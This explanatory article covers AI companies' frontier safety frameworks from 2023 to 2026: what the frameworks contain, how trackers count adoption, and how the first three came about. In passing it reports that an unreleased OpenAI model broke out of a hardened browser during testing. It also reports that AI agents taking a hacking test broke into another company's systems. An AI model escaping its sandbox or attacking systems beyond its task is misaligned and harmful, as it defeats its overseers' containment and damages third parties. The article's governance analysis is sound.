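# When AI developers published frontier safety frameworks, and which never did, 2023 to 2026

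## What a frontier AI safety framework is

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. These risks include help with biological weapons, automated attacks on computer systems, and AI that accelerates AI research beyond people's ability to oversee it. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, some of them after promising to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The titles vary. For example, Magic, a coding start-up, called its document an AGI Readiness Policy, and the chip maker NVIDIA called its document a Frontier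 AI Risk Assessment.

### Frontier models, training compute and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time. The frontier moves, so a model that belonged to it two years ago may be ordinary now, and this makes the term awkward for anyone who has to write a rule around it. Lawmakers and researchers therefore often use a stand-in, training compute, which is the total arithmetic that went into training a model. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would then need roughly

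6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training compute is appealing largely because a company can estimate it before running any safety tests. But it is only a proxy for capability, because better data or training methods can make one model far more capable than another trained with the same compute.

The parameters of a trained model are also called its weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some companies release a model's weights online for anyone to download, run and modify, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. A company that runs its model as a service can monitor for misuse, close accounts and add safeguards later, but it can't do this for copies that other people already hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says another reason to guard weights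 is that people who have them may be able to remove the safeguards the developer trained in.

### The parts of a framework

METR compared the twelve documents and found nine elements that recur, though only three of the nine appear in every one.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
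| Deployment safeguards | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | none |

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection than usual. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A threshold is meant to let the company act on what a model could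 do before anyone has done it. Cohere's framework concentrates instead on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR found no threshold of this type in it.

Evaluations are tests a company uses to measure how close a model is to a threshold. They can easily understate the danger. A model that fails a hacking task in a bare chat window may pass it with tools, more computing time and a few hundred attempts, all of which an attacker would supply. Elicitation means drawing out the model's full ability during a test. Companies also have to decide whether to test during training, before release, after release, or at all three points.

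If a model is past a threshold, or near it, the company needs two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards apply to people who use the model in the normal way. Anthropic's list for its weapons threshold includes classifiers (smaller programs that screen what goes into the model and what comes out), exemptions for vetted users, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. Security of model weights protects against people who would steal the model file to bypass those safeguards. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure this security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, with higher levels meant to stop stronger attackers.

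Halting conditions set out what a company will do if the protections are not ready. It can promise to hold back a release, to stop developing the model, or both. Stopping development usually sets a company back more, because it falls behind its competitors, whereas a company that delays a release can keep improving the model in the meantime. Amazon, xAI and Naver promised to hold back a release but not to stop development.

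Accountability provisions set out who checks that the company follows its framework. At Anthropic, a designated officer approves development and deployment decisions, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company plans to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. The board approves changes to the policy. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

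### One threshold, from test result to required action

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, sets thresholds that the company calls critical capability levels. A model reaches one of these, "Cyber uplift level 1", when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

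Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, staff run what the company calls early warning evaluations. They give the model extra computing time and supporting software so that the results reflect what other people could build with it. They then compare the results with an alert threshold, which the company designs to be reached while the model may still be short of the critical level. This leaves a safety buffer, since the model may improve before the next full assessment.

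If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind must assess how close it is to the critical level, consulting outside experts as needed, and write a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and the risk looks acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

If the model has reached the critical level, the company recommends protecting its weights at "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. It considered recommending stronger security because states might want to steal such a model, but decided that the harm to innovation would probably outweigh the benefit, since defenders can automate too. Before release, staff build safeguards, test them by attacking them, and assess the remaining risk in writing. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence,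 that the system poses an acceptable risk. An internal governance body reviews these documents, and the company may release the model only if that body finds the remaining risk acceptable. After release, staff monitor for incidents, and any material change to the safety case goes back for review.

This chain leaves a lot of room for judgement. The framework does not set a test score that would trigger the alert or name the governance body. The company may use weaker security if rival models with similar abilities have weaker security, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It also does not have to stop training a model that crosses the cyber level, because the review of safeguards applies only to outside releases.

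OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, had reached this level. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

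In further testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. While taking that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed the model at Critical and initially restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI released the model two days later.

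So the framework changed what OpenAI did, though it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer, but it attributes that to a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI itself decided both that Astra had crossed the line and that the safeguards were good enough.

### System cards, principles and government frameworks

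Companies publish several other documents about safety, and it is easy to take one of them for a framework.

A system card, or model card, reports what the developer tested on one model, what it found, and which safeguards it applied. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that such cards are meant to give essential information on a model, including its known limitations and safety performance. A framework comes first and applies to models that do not exist yet. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported the model's results and referred readers to the full system card for details, but the rule that defined "Critical" was already in the Preparedness Framework. The two kinds of document often refer to each other. For instance, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the framework's capability levels. However,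 a company can publish a card with every release without making any commitments about the next one.

General AI principles state the values a company wants all its AI work to respect, such as fairness or social benefit. Unlike a frontier safety framework, they don't specify dangerous capabilities that would trigger action. Google has had such principles for years, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* describes the framework as something the company uses alongside them.

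Governments write risk frameworks too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Both give general advice to organisations, and a developer can follow them without saying what it will do with its own models. The names can be confusing, since xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its own document a Risk Management Framework. Unlike the US and Chinese documents, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out what companies should put in their own frameworks. Under one of its measures, a company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

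Some companies now have more than one document that could count as a frontier safety framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents.

### Why publication matters

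A company could follow all these steps in private, and some may, but publishing them gives outsiders a text to hold the company to. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company wrote that it could not commit to the second list on its own. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only for as long as it believes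 its lead is significant. Readers may find the company's reasoning persuasive or self-serving, but they can debate it because the texts are public. METR indexes the successive versions in *Published company policies* to make them easier to compare.

Laws have also begun to refer to these documents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and a developer that violates its own framework can be fined.

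Many of the existing frameworks are too vague to commit developers to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. They found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to decisions as serious as pausing development. They acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect comparing a young field with older ones, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still have scored 54%. The history that follows covers not the quality of the frameworks but which developers published one, when, and which never have.

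## Deciding when a company has adopted a framework

On 19 February 2025, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul pledge had fallen short on at least one part of it. The following month, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, out of twenty that had signed by then. Both counts are correct, but they give opposite impressions of whether most companies kept their promise. The Midas Project judged whether what companies had written met the pledge, while METR listed the documents that existed.

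A dataset of adoption events needs rules for unclear cases, and they should be set before anyone looks at the totals. Each developer's record needs only the date from which the company could have adopted a framework and the date on which it did. If the company never adopted one, the record instead has the last date on which someone checked and found none.

### Which companies belong in the count

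The risk set at a given moment is the group of developers that could have adopted a framework but had not yet done so. A company leaves the set when it publishes its framework.

The simplest choice is to include only the signatories, because they all made the same promise and the list is public. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve signatories with a framework and six without: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put the remaining two of the twenty signatories, IBM and Samsung, in a separate note.

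A count of signatories is skewed because companies chose whether to sign. Those already planning to publish a framework gave up little by signing, and those that didn't want one could decline. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most leading Western developers signed at Seoul, but only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu, did. DeepSeek and Alibaba have never signed, so the count leaves them out however good their models are.

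The other choice is to include every developer near the capability frontier, whether or not it promised anything. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, does roughly this in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It chose nine companies using the public model leaderboard Arena, as it stood on 11 April 2026, and evidence of continued investment. It also required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Five of the nine had a framework; DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) did not.

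That sample works for grading companies in 2026 but less well for a history. It leaves out any developer that had a leading model in 2023 and has since stopped investing in new ones. The regional rule could also bring in a company that would not qualify on capability, and the institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date. For a history, it is better to identify which developers were near the frontier at each date.

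Both groups are worth counting, but in separate percentages. The signatory set shows whether companies kept a promise, and the frontier set shows whether the companies building the strongest models have a framework. In both sets, Google and Google DeepMind count as one developer, as do Zhipu and Z.ai.

### When the clock starts

A company's founding date is easy to look up, but a delay counted from it mostly reflects the company's age. Google was founded in 1998, so it would appear 25 years late in adopting an idea that METR introduced in 2023.

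A company's first frontier-scale model is a better starting point, because that is when the company first has something for a framework to govern. It is also harder to date, because many developers do not disclose training compute and what counts as frontier scale keeps changing. Two careful researchers could easily choose dates several months apart.

The signing of the pledge gives an exact date from which to measure how long companies took to publish a framework. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, dates the commitments to 21 May 2024 in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs by then, so their waiting times would be negative. An analysis that starts at the signing has to leave out these three earliest adopters and can describe only the other seventeen signatories. The four companies that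 joined later also need later starting dates.

The sensible compromise is to measure the time to publication from a different date for each set. For signatories, it runs from the day the company signed. For the frontier set, it runs from the company's first frontier-scale model or 1 September 2023, whichever is later, because this kind of document did not exist before then. The September date is a convention, and it makes Anthropic look very fast because Anthropic's publication that month defined the start of the period.

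### Two invented companies

Suppose a company called Alder signed the pledge on 21 May 2024. On 3 June 2026, a researcher searches its website and finds no framework. Alder's wait is censored, meaning that observation ended before the event happened, so we know only that the wait is longer than 24 months.

The analysis should keep Alder in the risk set for its 24 months and then remove it without recording an adoption. Recording 24 months as its waiting time would be wrong, because Alder may publish next week or never. Dropping Alder would be worse, because it would make the group look more punctual than it is. If three other signatories each published after nine months, the average without Alder would be nine months.

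How far a company's record extends therefore depends on when someone last checked. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on Mistral up to 3 June 2026, so Mistral's record can extend at least to that date. If the latest evidence on another company is METR's December 2025 list, that company's record must stop in December 2025, because nobody has checked the months since.

Suppose Birch, which has sold translation software since 2019, trains its first frontier-scale model in June 2025 and publishes a framework that December. Birch is a late entrant, so it joins the risk set in June and stays there for six months. Suppose also that the set had 20 developers in February 2025 and that five of them published frameworks that month. The hazard, meaning the share of the risk set that adopts in a given period, was then 5/20, or 25%. Adding Birch and four similar latecomers to the February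 total would lower the hazard to 5/25, or 20%, even though none of these latecomers had a frontier model at the time.

### Which document counts

METR defines these policies loosely, as protocols for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art models at "an acceptable level", and notes that nobody has agreed what level is acceptable. The Seoul pledge is stricter because it commits companies to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduce it. All twelve documents meet METR's definition, but only nine meet the Seoul standard, since those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds.

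Even a yes-or-no table of what each framework contains depends on who reads the documents. METR changed several of its codings between March and December 2025. For example, it newly credited Cohere with deployment safeguards and NVIDIA with conditions for halting development. Its list showed no new version of either document, so METR may have read the same text differently. But the list may have missed revisions, since it lacked a July 2025 revision of Meta's framework that the Future of Life Institute recorded. METR credited the same nine companies with capability thresholds in both editions, so thresholds are a fairly safe basis for a strict definition of adoption.

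Under a strict coding, a draft should count as adoption only if its rules already apply to the company's models. OpenAI called its first Preparedness Framework a beta and did not replace it until April 2025, but under the beta it could already deploy a model only if the model's risk score was "medium" or lower after safeguards. xAI's draft of February 2025 described procedures that "could be used", and METR found no condition for halting in it. OpenAI's adoption therefore dates from December 2023, and xAI's from its final version of 20 August 2025. Under a broad coding, both drafts count, so xAI's adoption dates from February 2025.

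A document that covers only on-device models, such as Samsung's, doesn't count as a framework under either coding, because models small enough to run on a phone are seldom a company's most capable. A summary of existing governance, such as IBM's, doesn't count either if it has no plan for severe risks. In March 2025 METR called the Samsung and IBM texts "similar documents" but left them out of its list of twelve.

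The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has written a framework, but this doesn't count as adoption by a Chinese company unless that company publicly applies the framework to its own models. The same rule applies to collective pledges. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese state research institute. The Future of Life Institute shows these commitments to its graders for reference, but still records that none of the three companies has published a framework.

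A company may also give a framework to a regulator and nobody else. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which expects companies to write a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no public one. A framework that only a regulator has seen isn't an adoption event, because outsiders cannot hold the company to a document they haven't seen. It should still be recorded in a separate field, since a company that keeps its plans private may have different reasons from one that has no plans. In a puzzling example, Zhipu told the institute in 2026 that it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk, and an internal plan for keeping advanced AI controllable, but had not yet published an official framework.

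Companies also rename and replace their frameworks. Meta followed its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026 and numbered the new document version 2. Meta's adoption date remains February 2025, because adoption is dated from a company's first published framework. Likewise, Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework does not count as a second adoption. If a company's first document meets only the broad definition and a later one meets the strict definition, the company gets two adoption dates, one for each definition.

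A company that withdraws its framework, or rewrites it so heavily that it no longer meets the definition, still counts as having adopted one. Deleting the adoption would make the history depend on what is online today. It is better to add a withdrawal date, so that readers can count both the companies that ever adopted a framework and those with one in force. A framework that has been weakened but still meets the definition has not been withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, but all four still have frameworks.

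### Where the trackers disagree

Much of the disagreement between the three main trackers comes from the companies they cover and the questions they ask.

| | METR, December 2025 | The Midas Project, February 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 20 signatories | 16 first signatories | 9 developers, chosen largely by capability |
| Question | Has it published a framework? | Has it fulfilled every part of the pledge? | How good are its safety practices, including any framework? |
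| Meta | Published | Fell short | Published |
| xAI | Published | Fell short | Published |
| Mistral | Not published | Fell short | Not published |
| DeepSeek | Not covered | Not covered | Not published |

The Midas Project's pass-or-fail result is the easiest to misuse, because a company could fall short even if it had adopted a framework. The ten that fell short include Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not. The project's letter grades are more informative, but they measure quality rather than adoption. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The project graded only the first sixteen signatories, so its tracker does not cover later ones such as 01.AI and MiniMax.

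Zhipu is the only company on which the sources really contradict each other. In November 2025, an indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list put Zhipu among the companies that had not published. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025), Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress", but the institute's own grading sheet recorded that it had found no public framework. By July 2026, Zhipu's survey answer had changed to unpublished, and the institute coded the framework as unpublished too.

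Zhipu may have published something and removed it. A more mundane explanation is that the survey option combined publication with implementation, so a company implementing internal rules might have picked it. The November sheet then seems to have repeated the company's answer. A coder should ask for the document, and without one Zhipu counts as a non-adopter for the whole period.

The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) states that twelve companies published frameworks "in 2025". The total is correct and undisputed, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first published theirs in 2023 or 2024, and their 2025 publications were revisions. A dataset based on that sentence would misdate the three earliest adoptions.

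### Dating a page that has changed

Companies often replace a framework without leaving the old text online. Meta, for instance, used the same web address for its February 2025 framework and the July revision, so a reader who followed METR's March link after the revision would have found the newer text. A researcher has to combine several kinds of evidence to recover the original date.

The best evidence of the adoption date is usually a dated announcement from the company, if an archived copy or a news report from the time confirms it. The next best is the date printed on the document. File names can help, but they often refer to a draft or a later version. Amazon's file name contains both "2-7" and "2-9", which could mean 7 and 9 February, but the file may have gone online on another day. The file for xAI's draft is dated 20 February 2025, but there may have been an earlier version.

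Web archives can then narrow the range. Suppose an archive saved a company's safety page without a framework on 3 February and with one on 14 February. If the company also posted an announcement dated 9 February, the researcher should use that date. Without the announcement, the company could have published the framework at any time between the two copies. The researcher should record the whole interval and use 14 February, the first day with proof. If a deadline fell on 10 February, nobody can tell from the archive whether the company met it, so any result that depends on this should be calculated both ways. Checking the rest of the site can also help, because the company may have posted the document elsewhere first.

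Copies of trackers are useful for the same reason. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves part of METR's list as it stood on 20 March 2026, with exact dates for Meta (3 February 2025) and Microsoft (8 February 2025). The wiki's title and description wrongly present METR's page, which is a list of policies, as an analysis of safety cases. Dates from a copy like this are good leads, but they still need checking against the company's own material.

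Recent changes are easier to date. Open Terms Archive has checked the policies of twelve generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025, so changes to the pages it covers can be dated to within about half a day. The Midas Project logs changes to corporate safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower, which it describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Companies that follow the safety chapter of the EU Code must give each framework update a version number, a date and a changelog. These sources are little help in dating events from February 2025, when many of them happened.

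### The codebook

Under a broad definition, a developer adopts a framework on the first day it publishes its own document, draft or final, on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable general-purpose models. Twelve companies had met this definition by December 2025, including xAI, which met it in February 2025.

Under the strict definition, the document must also set at least one threshold of capability or risk, and at least one condition under which the company will halt development or deployment. A draft counts only if its rules already apply. Nine companies met this definition by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. xAI first met it in August 2025.

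The remaining rules are the same for both:

- A signatory enters the risk set on the day it signs. If it has already published, it stays out of any calculation that starts with the pledge.
- A frontier developer enters when a public comparison such as Arena first ranks one of its own general-purpose models among those of the ten leading developers, but no earlier than 1 September 2023.
- A non-adopter's record ends on the last date someone checked, or on the day the company closes or stops developing its own models.
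- Renaming or revising a framework does not change the adoption date, and a withdrawal gets a date of its own.
- Counts use the broad definition unless the text specifies the strict one.

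## September 2023 to May 2024: the first three frameworks

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework on 19 September, and METR, then called ARC Evals, published the proposal behind it a week later. METR had been consulting several parties about the idea, and it credited much of the thinking to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Anthropic's policy was the nearest thing to a pilot. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, METR helped Anthropic write the policy and had tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before their release.

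### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things such a policy should contain: the test results that would make it unsafe to keep building stronger models, the protections the company needs, its testing procedures, a plan to pause if the dangers exceed what the protections can handle, and ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments.

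One of METR's examples is a model that can help people make biological weapons. Its developer couldn't deploy the model, even internally, without safeguards that stop every user, including its own staff, from getting that help. The developer would also need security good enough to prevent theft of the weights. Without it, the developer would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models with the same ability.

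METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought fears about AI were premature. Development would stop only if tests found a danger, so the two groups could support the same policy while expecting different results. The policy works only if the tests are good, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

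METR also worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones carried on. It therefore proposed an escape clause that would, in some cases, let a company continue if it had exhausted its other options, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the government that continuing was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient anyway. In October 2023 it edited the post after some readers worried that people would think METR was offering these policies as a good substitute for regulation.

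### What the first versions promised

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or succeed at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have stronger security in place before training such a model, and not to deploy it until expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. It also promised to pause if the protections weren't ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

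A model could become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. (If a new method lets a company do with 100 units of compute what used to take 200, those 100 units count as 200 units of effective compute.) Anthropic also aimed to make the tests sensitive enough that a model would trigger them at a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

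If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would narrowly escape detection, but the next test would come at 4 × 99 = 396 units, still well short of 600. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run.

A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. One round of tests had also finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

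OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The company planned to score each frontier model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It would score the model before and after adding safeguards. The score after safeguards would determine whether OpenAI could release the model and whether it could keep developing it. OpenAI could therefore still release a very dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough, and it noted that limiting release to trusted users might be one such safeguard.

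OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, made the decisions by default, and the board could reverse them. An internal advisory group made recommendations but could not block anything. The company called its thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard showed "X%" in place of most test results. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, as saying "We really need to have science".

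Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described it as exploratory and gave early 2025 as the target for putting it fully into practice. The framework defined levels of dangerous capability, such as a model being able to acquire resources and run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. It also defined levels of security and of deployment safeguards. But it didn't specify which levels of security and safeguards each capability would require, and Google DeepMind (2024) left that for future versions.

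| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
| Main dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse; self-replication | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological attacks; cyberattacks; faster AI research |
| New tests when effective compute grows | 4 times | More than 2 times | 6 times (an aim) |
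| If protections are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" | Hold deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

Google DeepMind's promise to stop was the weakest of the three because the company could run more tests instead of stopping. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the full document was only six pages long. Another post there, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expressed hope that the company was rushing to publish something before the following week's summit in Seoul and would soon share something stronger.

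That guess about the timing is plausible, because Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul commitments and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at the summit. But the company did not give that reason, and it had been developing tests for dangerous capabilities and trying them on its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable deadline.

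### Seven companies and two governments

In July 2023, before the first framework was published, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments covered matters such as red-teaming, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated content and reporting what models can do. None required a company to name a capability that would make it stop developing or deploying a model.

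Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

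These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company with good security may prefer not to describe it. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. Even so, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence for almost half of what they checked, a year or more after most of the companies had signed.

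Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government made a more specific request, asking leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas. On 27 October it published links in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) to answers from the same seven companies that had signed at the White House in July.

Only one of the nine areas, "responsible capability scaling", was about managing the risks of future, more dangerous models. The others included vulnerability reporting, security, safety research and controls on training data, so a company could answer most of the request by describing what it already did. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer on that one area, cited the policy the company had published in September. The other six companies had no framework to cite. OpenAI would not publish its own for another seven weeks,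 and METR does not list any of the seven answers as a framework.

### Why these three moved first

All seven companies had signed the same White House pledge and answered the same British request, but only three had a framework by the end of May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not publish one until February 2025, and Inflection was still on METR's list of companies without one in December 2025. A lack of money did not hold back Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, which were all far richer than Anthropic.

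The early adopters were closer to the frontier than most of the others. The July 2023 White House text named four language models among its examples of the strongest models then available: GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. The first three belonged to the companies that published the first frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Inflection had no model among the examples. Amazon had one but did not publish a framework until 2025.

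The leaders of all three companies had also said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. In May 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, each a co-founder, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senior people at Microsoft signed it too, so belief at the top was not enough to make a company publish a framework this early. But the three co-founders also ran their companies, which gave them more power to act on that belief.

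Having staff who already worked on the problem probably mattered too. Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks before it wrote its policy. OpenAI assigned a dedicated preparedness team to run its framework, and Google DeepMind's frontier safety team coordinated the writing of its framework. These people knew the tests and could draft commitments around them. Anthropic and OpenAI had also already worked with ARC Evals, although ARC Evals may have sought them out because their models were strong and their leaders were interested.

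All three developers kept their most capable models closed, whereas Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models. Anthropic's first policy warned that a level 3 model with released weights might be unable to pass the required red-teaming. A similar framework would therefore have put Meta's open releases at risk. But this can't explain why Amazon and Inflection had no framework, since they also kept their main models closed.

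Microsoft and Amazon may also have waited because they sold other companies' models as well as their own. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models and Amazon offered Anthropic's, and Anthropic's policy required its distributors to accept the same or similar safety measures. Executives at Microsoft and Amazon may have felt that another company was already handling the most dangerous models. But this is a guess, and both companies were also building their own models.

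These explanations can't be separated with only three adopters and four others, especially as the adopters had all of the traits at once. The most convincing account is probably that the adopters were run by people who expected severe risks, might soon create those risks themselves, and had specialists who could write the policy.

Imitation also played a part. Anthropic (2023) hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies competed to solve safety problems, and Anthropic (2026) claimed some success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. In its framework, OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' responsible scaling policies and linked to METR's post. Google DeepMind credited the wider discussion of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the term the British government had used in its request.

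### Later versions

All three companies have since changed what they promise, and the biggest change was to Anthropic's promise to pause. Its first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe. As GovAI explains, the second version, from October 2024, widened this to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic cited competition and the limits of its tests. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked for help with its 2023 proposal, led the rewrite. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause if it chose.

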